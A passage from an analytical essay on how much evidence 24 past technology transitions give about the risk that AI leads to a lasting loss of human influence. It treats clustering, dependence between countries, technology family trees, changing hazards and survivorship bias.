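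Historians can at least ask what a given ρ would mean. In the beta-binomial model, if one transition in a period fails, the chance that another one in that period fails is p + ρ(1 − p). With p at 10%, that is 28% for ρ = 0.2, 55% for ρ = 0.5 and 82% for ρ = 0.8. So historians would be asking, roughly, how likely it is that the transition to the motor vehicle would also have gone badly if electrification had ended with people in general losing their influence over the economy and the state.

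If people had lost their influence for good during electrification, they would probably have had little left to keep when cars arrived, so a second failure would have been very likely. One could blame the loss on electricity alone and not score the motor vehicle as a second failure, but one couldn't score it as a success either. A milder outcome such as mass unemployment could come and go with each technology, which would justify a lower ρ. Even for a permanent loss of influence, someone could defend a lower ρ by arguing that the danger is specific to one technology, like a grid that a single company can switch off. But the permanence of the loss makes values below 0.5 hard to defend, at least for technologies that spread at the same time.

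### Four clusters are very few

Economists often have correlated data with enough variation in the outcomes to estimate the effect of clustering instead of assuming it. But the estimate becomes unreliable when there are few clusters, because the usual method averages over clusters and its mathematical justification requires their number to grow without limit. Cameron and Miller say "few" has no clear cutoff and may mean fewer than 20 clusters or fewer than 50, depending on the data.

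In two sets of simulations, a researcher tests a true claim using a test that should wrongly reject it 5% of the time. In the first set, the test rejected the claim 6.8% of the time with 30 clusters, 11.8% with 10 and 20.8% with 5. In the second, which used different data, the rates were 6.3% with 50 clusters and 11.5% with 6. Unequal cluster sizes raised the rate from about 12% with ten equal clusters to 18.3% when half of the ten were five times as large as the others.

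The list of 24 has four clusters, fewer than in any of these simulations, and the largest is more than three times the size of the next. Cameron and Miller (2022) add in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that the "few clusters" problem can occur even with many clusters, so dividing history more finely wouldn't automatically remove it.

Most corrections for clustering need outcomes that vary. The cluster bootstrap, for example, repeatedly resamples whole clusters at random to see how much the result changes. With four clusters and no failures, every resample would also contain no failures, so its results would show no uncertainty. The beta-binomial bound avoids this problem by assuming a value for the correlation, ρ, so it makes sense to report the bound for several values of ρ.

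### How many separate stretches of time are there?

The division into four periods is crude. It puts the steam engine and the internet, two centuries apart, in the same cluster and gives them the same correlation as the motor vehicle and the aeroplane. Cameron and Miller point out that in data that follow people or places over time, the correlation usually fades as the time between observations grows, so clustering does less harm than a constant correlation would suggest.

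One can instead count cases by how long a society takes to adjust to a technology. If adjustment takes 60 years, the 246 years from 1780 to 2026 contain about four separate windows, however many technologies began in them. Sixty years is roughly the time it takes for people who grew up with a technology to come to run institutions and then retire. If adjustment takes only 30 years, there are about eight windows.

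Cases within a window are connected because their outcomes depend on the same events. Between 1832 and 1884, the British Parliament extended the vote three times, and over much the same period it limited working hours in factories. A historian would cite these same reforms to show that Britain adjusted to the steam engine, the factory system or the railway. If the reforms had failed and a small class of owners had kept control of the state, all three transitions would look bad.

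The two world wars do the same for the early twentieth century. The list has separate entries for electricity, the internal combustion engine, the motor vehicle, the aeroplane and mass production, but all five scores depend largely on who won in 1945, because that outcome largely determined whether people in the industrial countries kept their influence.

Of the 14 modern technologies, two began to spread in 1780–1840 (steam engine, factory system), four in 1840–1900 (railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity), five in 1900–1960 (motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production) and three since 1960 (internet, biotechnology, nanotechnology). If the correlation is 0.5 between technologies in the same window and zero otherwise, the 14 are worth 6.1 independent cases by Kish's measure, compared with 1.9 when treated as a single cluster. Together with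 the three earlier periods, they give a beta-binomial bound of 21%, down from 30%.

This is more favourable to the argument from past technologies, and probably somewhat too favourable. Electricity began to spread in the late nineteenth century, but many farms in rich countries had none until well into the twentieth, so its adjustment continued into the next window. The modern period presumably contains between one cluster and four independent ones, which puts the bound between 21% and 30% if ρ is 0.5.

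All of these figures also depend on the ten technologies from before 1780. We know least about the outcomes of these technologies, although their wide spacing in time makes them look valuable. It is hard to say, for example, whether people in general lost influence when bronze arrived, or what that would have meant. If we use only the four modern windows and assume that everything within a window succeeds or fails together, the record is 0 failures in 4 and the bound is 53%. With 30-year windows, the record is 0 in 8 and the bound is 31%. These bounds apply to the risk per window, and several technologies spread in each window, so they are not directly comparable with a risk per technology.

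Investors make a similar mistake when they study long-term returns. Suppose an investor has 100 years of share prices and wants to know how shares perform over 20 years. A 20-year period can start in any of the first 81 years, so she can calculate 81 returns. But periods that start a year apart have 19 years in common. If yearly returns are independent, the 20-year returns for two such periods have a correlation of 0.95, and the average of all 81 is about as precise as an average of 4.4 independent ones. Five periods that don't overlap would give a slightly more precise average, because they count every year equally, while the 81 overlapping periods count the years near either end of the century less often. A crash in the middle of the century would appear in 20 of the 81 returns but would still be one event, just as the recovery from the Second World War is one event even if it appears in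 five of a historian's cases.

The analogy understates the historian's problem in one respect. An investor knows that a 20-year return takes exactly 20 years, but nobody knows how long an adjustment takes, and the length may differ between a railway and a water wheel.

### Transitions that aren't over

Four of the 14 modern transitions have not finished: computing, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology. If we count sixty years of adjustment from 1990, when the computer clearly met the definition of a general-purpose technology, the computing transition would last until 2050, even though the first electronic computers date from the 1940s.

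Doctors have a standard way of handling cases whose outcome isn't known yet. If a trial measures five-year survival and a patient joined two years ago, they record that she has survived two years and treat the remaining three as unknown. Treating the internet as a success is like counting her as a five-year survivor because she is still alive after two.

Leaving out the four unfinished transitions has little statistical effect. If the cases are independent, 20 remain and the bound rises from 11.7% to 13.9%. If the modern technologies form one cluster with ρ = 0.5, the bound rises only from 30% to 31%, because four more members add almost no information to a large cluster.

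The better reason to leave them out is that their outcomes aren't independent of the outcome for AI, which runs on computers and reaches most of its users over the internet. If AI does cause people to lose their influence, a historian in 2100 might well describe this as how the computer revolution ended. Counting computing as a past success therefore assumes part of what the argument is supposed to show. This objection applies to ITIF, which counts computing as a past success and also treats AI as a continuation of it. If it is, the transition to computing is still under way and nobody knows how it will end.

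### What measured costs make possible

Correlated data on technology don't always lead to such wide bounds. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) asked how well a technology's past costs predict its future costs. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. Most records were short, often covering only 15 or 20 years.

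They pretended to be at some date in the past, used the previous six years of costs to forecast the following ones, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Doing this for every possible starting year and every horizon up to 20 years gave them 6,391 forecast errors. These errors were far from independent, because forecasts from neighbouring years used mostly the same data and covered mostly the same future, as with overlapping investment returns.

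Farmer and Lafond accounted for overlap by simulation rather than by estimating an effective sample size. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, so that shocks accumulate over time. They used the model to generate an artificial history for each technology, as long as the real one, and ran the entire forecasting exercise on the artificial data. Repeating this many times showed how large the errors would typically be if the model were true. Because the artificial errors overlapped in the same way as the real ones, the comparison was fair without any correction to the number of cases.

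The procedure also gave evidence that successive changes in cost were correlated. A model that treated these changes as independent predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, and the test firmly rejected it. A version in which a shock carries over partly into the next year fitted well. The individual records were much too short to estimate the strength of this carry-over for each technology, so the study used a single value for all of them. The value that best matched the forecast errors was 0.63, while an average over the individual records gave 0.25. Even with thousands of forecasts, the strength of the correlation was hard to estimate precisely, though the data could rule out zero.

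A technology's cost changes every year, and the changes show how large the surprises are and whether one surprise tends to follow another. Twenty years of cost data contain 19 such changes. A transition produces only one outcome after several decades. If no transition in the record failed, the record can't show how failures would cluster, or even which successes were comfortable and which were narrow escapes.

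The 53 technologies aren't fully independent either. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of them as chemicals or metals, and many of those records come from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. They modelled correlation over time within each technology, but not shocks that hit several technologies at once, such as a jump in the price of oil. Shared shocks are the main problem for the list of 24.

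One could try to borrow their approach by scoring past transitions on a scale, for instance by how much wages' share of national income or the share of adults with a vote changed in the decades after each technology arrived. Because such figures vary, one could measure how similar they are within a period. But this would give a correlation for wages or votes, and using it for lasting disempowerment would require assuming that rare disasters cluster in the same way as ordinary changes. That is risky because correlation can matter much more in extreme years than in ordinary ones. For Pluto and Tasche's 300 borrowers, allowing for correlation raised the bound from 0.23% to 0.37% at a confidence level of 50%, which concerns ordinary years, and from 2.28% to 9.84% at 99.9%, which concerns extreme ones.

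## What changes when the societies share institutions?

So far, each technology has counted as a single worldwide case. It could instead count once per country, since Britain, Germany and Japan, for example, each had to adjust to the railway. With 20 countries, the list of 24 technologies would become 480 cases. If none of them failed and all were independent, the upper bound would fall from 11.7% to 0.6%, and the Laplace estimate from 3.8% to 0.2%.

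Some of these cases never existed, since countries such as Belgium did not exist in 8000 BC and could not have adjusted to farming then. But even the 14 technologies since steam would provide 280 cases and a bound of 1.1%. Whether that bound is meaningful depends on how independently the 20 countries adjusted.

### Galton's objection

Anthropologists ran into this problem in the nineteenth century. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Edward Tylor compared the marriage customs of about 350 peoples, counting how often two customs occurred together and how often they would do so by chance. More than thirty peoples named a father after his child, so a missionary in southern Africa became Ra-Mary, "father of Mary". In 22 of these peoples, husbands also lived with their wives' families, while Tylor expected 11 by chance. He hoped to infer from such figures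 which causes act on all of humankind.

In *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*, the statistician Francis Galton pointed out that peoples can also share customs because one borrowed them from another or because both inherited them from a common ancestor. Suppose that 12 of the 22 peoples descend from a single people that happened to have both customs. They would count as one coincidence, not 12, and Tylor's result would disappear. This became known as *Galton's problem*.

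One response was to choose societies with as little shared history and borrowing as possible. According to an encyclopedia entry on the *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, the anthropologist George Murdock sorted 1,267 societies into 200 cultural provinces. In *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample* (1969), Murdock and White chose the best-described society from each of 186 provinces and tied each society to a particular community and date. The sample includes the Basques and the Irish but no English, French or Germans. A historian who chose countries for a study of the railway in the same way would end up with far fewer than 20.

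Data on languages show how much a pattern can depend on counting related cases separately. Across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds, with a correlation of 0.39. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, found a correlation of 0.58 between language families but −0.07 within them. A language with more speakers than its relatives therefore doesn't tend to have more sounds. The pattern comes from differences between families, and there are far fewer than 1,182 families.

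### Comparing modern countries

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, examined the same problem in modern countries. They first looked at how well location and shared cultural ancestry predict a country's wealth, inequality and values. They measured ancestry using the family tree of the languages spoken in each country. The two factors often explained more than half of the differences between countries.

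Most researchers nevertheless treat countries as independent. Claessens and his co-authors reviewed 100 highly cited studies, half on economic development and half on cultural values. Only 42% of the development studies and 8% of the values studies contained any analysis that controlled for dependence between countries. Of the 4,308 analyses in total, an estimated 5% of those on development and 1% of those on values controlled for it. Newer studies did no better than older ones.

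To find out how much harm this does, they simulated data for 236 nations. Each nation had two characteristics with no effect on each other, but nearby or culturally related nations tended to have similar values of both. A sound test should find a relationship in about 5% of such datasets. When location explained 80% of the variation in both characteristics, an ordinary regression found a relationship in 77% of the datasets. When cultural ancestry explained 80%, it found a relationship in 36%.

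The usual controls didn't help much. With strong spatial dependence, controlling for latitude or longitude left the false positive rate above 50%, and comparing countries only within continents left it at 35%. When the dependence was cultural, comparing countries only within language families left it at 32%. These controls fail because countries in the same group still resemble their closest relatives more than their distant ones. Sorting countries into "Western" and "non-Western" would presumably have the same weakness. Models that let the correlation between two countries depend on how close they are removed the false positives due to cultural ancestry and reduced the rate under strong spatial dependence to 23%.

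Claessens and colleagues then added these better controls to 12 published correlations they had reproduced. For six of the 12, the data became compatible with no relationship. They don't claim to have refuted the original studies, because they reanalysed only the first and usually simplest version of each result.

### Replacing history with noise

Economists who study *historical persistence* look for long-lasting effects of the past, such as an effect of the slave trade on African incomes today. They compare many places, and their results often look overwhelming. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, checked whether random noise could produce equally impressive results. Their test works like this:

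1. Remove broad geographical trends from the historical variable, such as a difference between north and south.
2. Estimate how quickly the remaining similarity between places fades with distance.
3. Generate random noise with the same spatial pattern, which by construction has nothing to do with the modern outcome.
4. Run the original study's regression many times with noise in place of the historical variable, and count how often the noise appears to matter as much as the real history did.

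The test was feasible for 24 of the 30 studies collected from leading journals. With the original methods, noise should have been statistically significant in about 5% of runs, but in 21 of the 24 studies it was significant in more than 10%. In a study relating literacy in parts of South America to the distance from old Jesuit missions, noise was significant in 58.5% of runs, and about half the time it did at least as well as the actual distances. *The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly 2019) reports an earlier version of the test on 28 papers. Some historical variables in those papers had an apparent significance of one in a million, yet noise outperformed them more than a third of the time.

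Conley and Kelly then reanalysed all 30 studies with a flexible control for geographical trends. They also grouped the places into large regions, usually four, and treated only the regions as roughly independent. Most of the original studies had reported p-values of around 0.001 or lower, but only 2 of the 30 results were still significant at the 5% level. This doesn't show that the other 28 effects are absent. Conley and Kelly say that history's legacies may be as strong as their proponents believe, but that these data can't establish whether they are.

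### From correlations to failure rates

These studies test whether two things are related, whereas the argument from past technologies needs a failure rate. Both mistakenly count one inheritance as many cases, but this can distort a rate more than a correlation.

Conley and Kelly scattered 250 artificial towns over a map and gave each town values of two unrelated noise variables, both similar in neighbouring towns. The average of such a variable had about 20.5 times the variance it would have had with independent towns, so for estimating an average, the 250 towns gave about as much information as 12 independent ones. To test for a relationship between the two variables with the correct false positive rate, a researcher would have to raise the threshold for the t-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) from about 2 to 4.4, so for this test the 250 towns were equivalent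 to about 50 independent ones.

The difference arises because a test for a relationship goes wrong only to the extent that *both* variables cluster in the same places. An average goes wrong if the outcome clusters, and a failure rate is an average. (As the beta-binomial model showed, the bound from a clean record suffers somewhat less than an average does.)

The table shows the estimated effective sample size of the 480 cases by Kish's measure, followed by the 95% upper bound, under three illustrative assumptions.

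| How the cases are related | 24 technologies | 24 technologies in 20 countries |
|---|---|---|
| All cases are independent | 24 cases, 11.7% | 480 cases, 0.6% |
| Outcomes of the same technology in different countries have a correlation of 0.5 | 24 cases, 11.7% | 46 cases, 3.4% |
| Outcomes of any two cases in the same period have a correlation of 0.5 | 6.5 cases, 30% | 7.9 cases, 14% |

In the bottom row, 456 extra cases raise the effective sample size by 1.4, and adding more countries could never raise it above 8. The bound falls by half, because each additional country is another place where a failure could have shown up, but it is still higher than the bound for 24 independent cases. The bottom row probably understates the evidence from countries with little contact, while the top row greatly overstates the evidence from countries like Britain and Australia.

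The right-hand column also assumes that all 480 cases went well, which is much harder to accept than a clean record for humanity as a whole. A country-by-country count should include the peoples whom European settlers dispossessed. For example, the railway brought settlers and buffalo hunters to the Great Plains of North America, and the nations who lived there lost control of nearly all their land. A list of 20 present-day countries omits these nations only because it leaves out societies that did not survive as states.

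### Institutions that travelled

Whether countries adjusted to industry separately depends on where their remedies came from. Historians often credit factory laws, trade unions, a wider vote and social insurance for the adjustment, and all four spread from country to country.

Britain's Factory Act of 1833 restricted child labour in factories, and Prussia and France passed their own restrictions in 1839 and 1841. British engineers who emigrated to Australia in the 1850s set up a branch of their old union. Germany introduced compulsory sickness insurance in 1883. David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, went to Germany in 1908 to study its system, and Britain passed the National Insurance Act in 1911. Germany, Britain and the United States extended the vote to women between 1918 and 1920, in the aftermath of the same war and after campaigners had worked together across borders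 for decades.

Similar laws don't prove copying. Children worked long hours in Prussian mills as well as in British ones, and Prussian officials had their own reasons to object, including a worry about the health of future soldiers. If countries found the same remedy separately, their successes are much better evidence than if they had copied it. Galton pointed out that a table of similarities doesn't show which happened, but historians can sometimes tell from letters, official reports and visits like Lloyd George's.

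A copy also provides some evidence, since German insurance could have failed in Britain, where the state, the employers and the existing workers' societies were different. But its success there mostly shows that the institution could work in another country. The argument from past technologies depends on societies being able to *find* an institution that works before the damage from a new technology becomes permanent. Twenty countries that adopted a German invention count as roughly one test of that ability.

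Copying also makes the overall failure rate understate the risk to the first country that faces a problem. Governments prefer to copy what seems to have worked, so later adopters should fail less often, and counting every country equally averages their lower risk with the first country's. This matters for AI if it reaches most countries at about the same time, because they would then have no earlier adopter's mistakes to study.

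Settler colonies resemble their colonisers in institutions, norms and technologies, which Claessens and colleagues attribute to shared ancestry. Canada, Australia and New Zealand, for example, began with British law and British ideas about parliament. If those made the transition to steam go well, the three countries add little to the evidence from Britain.

### Japan, China and the Ottoman Empire

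Societies with different institutions should provide more information than societies that share them. If outcomes for a given technology in 19 countries have a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the 19 countries are equivalent to 1.9 independent cases. A twentieth country like them adds only 0.005 of a case, while a country whose outcome has a correlation of 0.2 with each of theirs adds 0.42. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a historian with time for one more country should choose Japan over Belgium.

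Japan under the Meiji emperor (1868–1912) is the most encouraging non-Western case, because it industrialised quickly and kept its independence. It is also one of the clearest examples of deliberate borrowing. Its leaders toured the United States and Europe from 1871 to 1873 to study how they worked. British engineers helped to build Japan's first railway, its 1889 constitution drew heavily on Prussia's, and its 1922 health insurance law followed the German model. Japanese women got the vote only in December 1945, under American occupation. Japan's current score therefore depends partly on the Second World War, which also determines the score for much of Western Europe.

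China under the Qing dynasty borrowed less and later. In 1877 its officials bought the country's first commercial railway, a short line near Shanghai, and had it torn up. In 1911 the government tried to nationalise railway lines with foreign loans, setting off protests in Sichuan that contributed to the dynasty's fall. It is hard to say whether people in general lost influence as a result, because most had little formal influence under the Qing.

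The Ottoman Empire borrowed heavily from European lenders, partly for railways, and defaulted in the 1870s. From 1881, a council of its foreign creditors collected some of its taxes. This was a real loss of control over the economy, and it lasted until the empire ended after the First World War.

These three cases seem to add more information than another Western European country would, and that information is less reassuring. But they are less independent than they look. The same few European powers supplied all three with engineers and loans and imposed treaties on them, so the outcomes partly reflect what Britain, France and Germany wanted. This makes it hard to tell whether the railway or foreign pressure caused what went wrong.

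Colonies add still less independent evidence. India had one of the world's largest railway networks by 1900, but British officials and investors decided where the lines went and who profited. If Indians had little influence over the railway, the cause was British rule, and a better or worse outcome would have depended largely on decisions in Britain. Claessens and colleagues left shared colonial history out of their simulations and warn that real comparisons between countries need to control for it too.

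An industrial version of the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample can't solve this problem, because trade and empire connected nearly every society on Earth by the time railways spread. Murdock and White could often use the earliest good description of a society, so most of the societies in their sample are preindustrial. Tylor already thought in 1889 that "there is nothing to be done" about peoples whose culture outsiders had remodelled.

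The cases at the other end of the list best meet Galton's requirement of independence. People domesticated plants separately in the Near East, China, Mexico and several other places, and writing arose separately in Mesopotamia and in Mexico, so these are repeated trials. But in both hemispheres, some early farming societies grew into states whose rulers took grain and labour from everyone else, often for thousands of years, so it is far from obvious that these trials belong in a record without failures.

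## What changes when each technology builds on earlier ones?

Most of the modern technologies on the list of 24 grew out of earlier ones, so separate inventions like farming and writing are unusual. Mine owners used steam engines to pump out water for almost a century before engineers put one on rails. The first public power stations, in the 1880s, used steam to drive their generators. Electronic computers need electricity, and the Internet connects computers, in many places through cables that run beside railway lines.

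Some of the rules for these technologies also built on earlier rules. In 1887, the US Congress set up a commission to stop railways from favouring some customers over others. In 1910, it gave the same commission power over telephone and telegraph companies. In 2015, American regulators applied a version of these rules to internet providers, but the change didn't last.

When technologies build on earlier ones, those in the same family may turn out alike, just as those from the same period may. The risk of failure may also rise or fall with each generation, which would make the average over the whole list a poor guide to the next technology.

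### Species on a family tree

Biologists comparing species have to deal with inherited similarity. At first they mostly dropped close relatives from their samples. Later they changed their statistics instead, so that they could keep all the data (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022, *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*).

In *Analysis of Comparative Data with Hierarchical Autocorrelation* (2008), the statistician Cécile Ané calculated how much information is lost when species share ancestry. In her model, a trait such as body size drifts at random, so after time t its value has variance σ²t around its starting point. When a species splits in two, both new species start from the same value and then drift independently. The covariance between two living species is therefore σ² times the length of their shared history.

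Ané asked how precisely we can estimate a trait's value in a common ancestor from data on its living descendants. For technologies, the trait would be something like how dangerous a transition is, and the ancestral value would be the level of danger from which all the lines of technology started. That starting level is the closest thing in the model to a common failure rate.

For flower diameter in 25 plant species, the effective sample size was 5.54, and the confidence interval was more than twice as wide as 25 independent species would have given. Three of the plants belong to a parasitic family with gigantic flowers. When Ané allowed for a sudden shift on that one branch, the ancestor's flower diameter became harder to estimate, and the effective sample size for it fell to 3.98. A tree of 49 mammals had an effective sample size of 6.11.

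Adding more species doesn't solve the problem, because the effective sample size has a ceiling:

n_e ≤ kT/t.

Here k is the number of branches leaving the root of the tree (the common ancestor), t is the length of the shortest of these branches, and T is the time from the root to the present.

To prove this, suppose we could measure the trait in each of the k lineages at time t after the root. These k values would be independent, each with variance σ²t, so their average would have variance σ²t/k. Every living species descends from one of those lineages and has drifted further since, so we can't learn more about the ancestor from any number of living species than from those k values. A single living species has variance σ²T, so matching the k values would take σ²T ÷ (σ²t/k) = kT/t independent species.

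### An invented tree of technologies

Suppose that all technologies go back to a common stock of tools and habits 10,000 years ago. Three lines descended from it, say farming, metalworking and record-keeping, and the first to branch did so after 4,000 years. Then k = 3, T = 10,000 and t = 4,000, so the ceiling is 3 × 10,000/4,000 = 7.5. The list would count as at most 7.5 independent cases, whether it had 24 technologies or 2,400.

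The actual effective sample size for 24 technologies depends on the rest of the tree. In Ané's formula for symmetric trees, we divide the length of each stage by the number of lineages alive during it, add up the results, and divide the tree's full time span by that sum. If each of the three lines splits into eight after 4,000 years, the sum is 4,000/3 + 6,000/24 = 1,583, and the effective sample size is 10,000/1,583, or 6.3. With ten times as many technologies, it would be 7.4.

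Kish's formula gives the same 6.3 for three clusters of eight with ρ = 0.4. This correlation comes from the tree, in which two technologies in the same line share 40% of their history.

Recent branches add very little to the effective sample size. Suppose instead that each of the three lines splits in two after 4,000 years, and that each of the resulting six splits into four only 250 years ago, around when steam power spread. This again makes 24 technologies, but now the sum is 4,000/3 + 5,750/6 + 250/24 = 2,302, and the effective sample size is 4.3. The 18 technologies added by the last split raise it by only about 0.06.

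Ané found something similar in the real trees, where about 15 well-chosen species gave nearly as high an effective sample size as all 25 plants or all 49 mammals. Species picked at random did worse. The best choices were lineages that branched off early, so a historian would do better to study writing or iron than a fifth technology descended from electricity.

The worst case is a single line of technologies that never branches. Suppose the railway, electricity, the computer and the Internet descended in strict order from the steam engine. If we could measure how dangerous the transition to steam was, the four later technologies would add nothing to our knowledge of the danger *before* steam, because each started from the point the previous one had reached.

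The ceiling applies to estimates of averages, but not to every estimate. Ané shows that estimates of how two traits change together keep improving as species are added, because every pair of sister species is a new comparison. Similarly, a researcher with data on many related technologies might learn whether faster spread goes with higher unemployment while learning little about the technologies' average danger.

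### Does the analogy hold?

*Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek 2018) proposes two alternatives to Ané's way of counting the 49 mammals. The first is based on how much of each species' value can't be predicted from all the other species, and it gives 9.4. The second uses mutual information, a measure of how much the values reveal about one another, and gives 14.1, though Bartoszek considers that formula provisional. Both are meant to measure all the distinct information in the sample, while Ané's 6.1 measures only the information about the mean. A base rate is a mean, so Ané's figure is the relevant one here.

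A defender of the argument from past technologies could reply that technologies lose their resemblance to their ancestors faster than this model allows. Bartoszek (2018), in *The phylogenetic effective sample size and jumps*, tried two changes to the model on simulated trees. In one, the trait can jump whenever a lineage splits. In the other, the trait is pulled back towards a fixed level, so the ancestor's influence fades. Both raised the effective sample size, although the gain from larger jumps seemed to level off before the species became fully independent. If societies keep steering each new technology back towards a normal level of danger, the 24 cases provide more independent evidence than they would if danger drifted freely. Ané says her limits on precision don't apply to the model with such a pull.

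Technologies also merge, whereas species mostly branch. The light bulb, for example, combines electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied the codes that the US Patent Office uses to classify what is new in an invention. Of all patents granted between 1790 and 2010, 77% had at least two codes. The share with only one code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% at the end of the period. In *The evolution of an ancient technology*, Buckley and Boudot (2017) found both branching and merging among the traditional looms of East and Southeast Asia.

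Merging doesn't remove the limit on what we can learn about the starting point. If lineages merge only after time t, every later technology still descends from the same k lineages. But merging makes the tree hard to draw, and without a tree we can't tell what k and t are. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* (Evans, Greenhill and colleagues, 2021) mentions a family tree of football in which Canadian football appeared closer to the American varieties than to rugby union, its actual ancestor. The paper advises researchers to check that their data fit a tree before using one to reconstruct the past. Nobody seems to have done this for the list of 24, so the ceiling of 7.5 illustrates the mathematics and is not an estimate.

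Another difference is that flower diameter is a measurement and failure is a yes-or-no outcome, but the broad conclusion holds for both. *When can we reconstruct the ancestral state?* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) extends it to several other models and cites earlier proofs for yes-or-no traits. In all these models, adding species can pin down the ancestral state only if the number of branches close to the root grows without limit.

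For yes-or-no traits, Bartoszek repeats an even stricter rule from earlier biologists, that the effective sample size can't exceed the number of times the trait independently changed. The several thousand living species of mammals all produce milk, but they probably inherited this from a common ancestor, so they count as one case of milk evolving. By this standard, 24 transitions without a failure might count as a single inherited success.

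That seems too harsh for technologies. Each transition was also a new opportunity to fail, and a long run without a failure is some evidence that failures are rare. How strong this evidence is for AI depends partly on whether the risk stayed the same from one transition to the next.

### Does the order matter?

Neither the Laplace estimate of 3.8% nor the upper bound of 11.7% depends on the order in which the technologies arrived. Statisticians call someone's beliefs about a series of outcomes *exchangeable* if the probability of any pattern depends only on how many failures it contains, not on where in the series they occur. Someone with exchangeable beliefs who learned that exactly one of the 24 transitions failed would think writing and the Internet equally likely to be the one that did.

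Beliefs about a series of yes-or-no outcomes are exchangeable if the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeable beliefs about an endless series amount to a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments (Poirier, 2010, *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*). It is as if every outcome came from the same coin, whose bias is unknown. Laplace's estimate treats outcomes this way, so anyone who quotes 3.8% as the risk of the next transition is assuming that order doesn't matter.

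The risk is unlikely to stay constant, and there are good reasons to expect either a rise or a fall. It could fall because people learn from earlier transitions. Boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century, until engineers, insurers and governments developed rules for building and inspecting them. Builders of later power stations could start from those rules.

Technologies grow more powerful over time. A government in 1800 could open some people's letters, while a government in 2000 could search the e-mail of millions. If each technology adds to what its owners could already do with earlier ones, it may become easier to take influence away from people in general and harder for them to win it back.

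Learning also depends on which problems people have faced. Boiler explosions were frequent and local, so engineers had plenty to study. If no transition has led to a lasting loss of influence, nobody has had practice recovering from one. Societies may have become good at handling accidents and unemployment without getting better at preventing such a loss.

### If the risk rises or falls

The effect of a trend is easier to see if we replace each failure probability p with a *hazard*, h = −ln(1 − p). The two are almost equal when p is small, but hazards can be added across transitions. The chance that all 24 transitions go well is e^−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h₂₄), which is at least 5% only if the hazards add up to no more than ln 20, or about 2.996.

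If each hazard is r times the one before, the first 24 add up to h₁(r²⁴ − 1)/(r − 1), and the 25th is h₁r²⁴. Setting the sum to 2.996 gives the highest hazard for the 25th transition that fits the record:

h₂₅ = 2.996 × r²⁴(r − 1)/(r²⁴ − 1).

- With a constant hazard, each one is simply 2.996/24 = 0.125, and converting back with p = 1 − e^−h gives the familiar 11.7%.
- If the hazard rises by 10% per transition, r²⁴ is 9.85, h₂₅ is 0.333, and the bound is about 28%.
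- If it falls by 10% per transition, r²⁴ is 0.080, h₂₅ is 0.026, and the bound is about 2.6%.

The table adds some other illustrative trends. The middle column is the risk of the first transition in the same scenario.

| Change in hazard per transition | Risk of the 1st transition | Upper bound for the 25th |
|---|---|---|
| +20% | 0.8% | 45.5% |
| +10% | 3.3% | 28.4% |
| +5% | 6.5% | 19.5% |
| none | 11.7% | 11.7% |
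| −5% | 19.1% | 6.0% |
| −10% | 27.8% | 2.6% |
| −20% | 45.2% | 0.3% |

A 10% trend isn't extreme. If the hazard rises by 10% with each transition, the next one is about ten times as dangerous as the domestication of plants was, and if it falls by 10% each time, the next one is about a twelfth as dangerous.

If the hazard rises with each transition, older cases tell us much less about the next one. With a rise of 10% per transition, the 24 clean cases limit the next risk only as tightly as 9 cases that were each as dangerous as the next transition. Finding more old cases would hardly help, since even an endless clean history stretching back before farming would lower the bound only to 25.9%, the same as 10 such cases. If the hazard instead falls by 10% per transition, the 24 cases limit the risk as tightly as about 115 such cases, because society came through many transitions that were more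 dangerous than the next one.

The effects of learning and of greater power could also roughly cancel out. If learning cuts the hazard by 10% per transition and greater power raises it by 10%, the hazard falls by a net 1% per transition, and the bound is 10.4%.

A clean record is equally probable (5%) in every row of the table, so we can't tell from the list which trend is right. To argue that the risk has fallen, one needs evidence that societies got better at preventing lasting losses of influence; to argue that it has risen, one needs evidence that such losses became easier to cause. All the bounds in the table also assume that the outcomes are otherwise independent, so inherited similarity would generally raise the bounds.

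### If a failure would have ended the line

When each technology builds on earlier ones, an early failure can prevent the later cases from happening. If the railway age had left a small group in permanent control, that group might have blocked electricity or the computer to protect its position. A partial precedent on the list is Japan, whose rulers banned travel abroad and restricted the building of large ships from the 1630s until the 1850s. The precedent is only partial because shipbuilding continued elsewhere, whereas a failure that affected people everywhere could have stopped a technology everywhere.

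When each technology builds on earlier ones, the 24 transitions are not independent trials. If any failure ends the line, a record can contain at most one failure, at its end, so 6 failures in 24 transitions would be impossible. With a 10% risk of failure at each transition, about half of histories would end within seven transitions.

Building on earlier technologies doesn't by itself change the bound. The chance of getting through 24 transitions is still (1 − p)²⁴, but p is now the risk of failure at each transition for a society that has come through all the earlier ones.

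The harder problem is that people can ask how AI will turn out only in a history that got as far as AI. A reporter who asks runners at the finish line of a marathon whether they dropped out will hear "no" from all of them, however hard the course was. If a failure with steam, the railway, electricity, the computer or the Internet would have prevented AI, then we would see those five successes however likely failure was. Leaving them out reduces the list to 19 cases and raises the bound from 11.7% to 14.6%. Writing and iron are arguably ancestors of AI too, and leaving out half of the list would raise the bound to 22%.

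There are two good replies to this. One is that history has got as far as AI, which is already a sign that the earlier risks were low, and nothing should be left out. Similarly, if most runners drop out of a race, a runner who expected to drop out but finishes has some reason to think that the course was easier than she feared.

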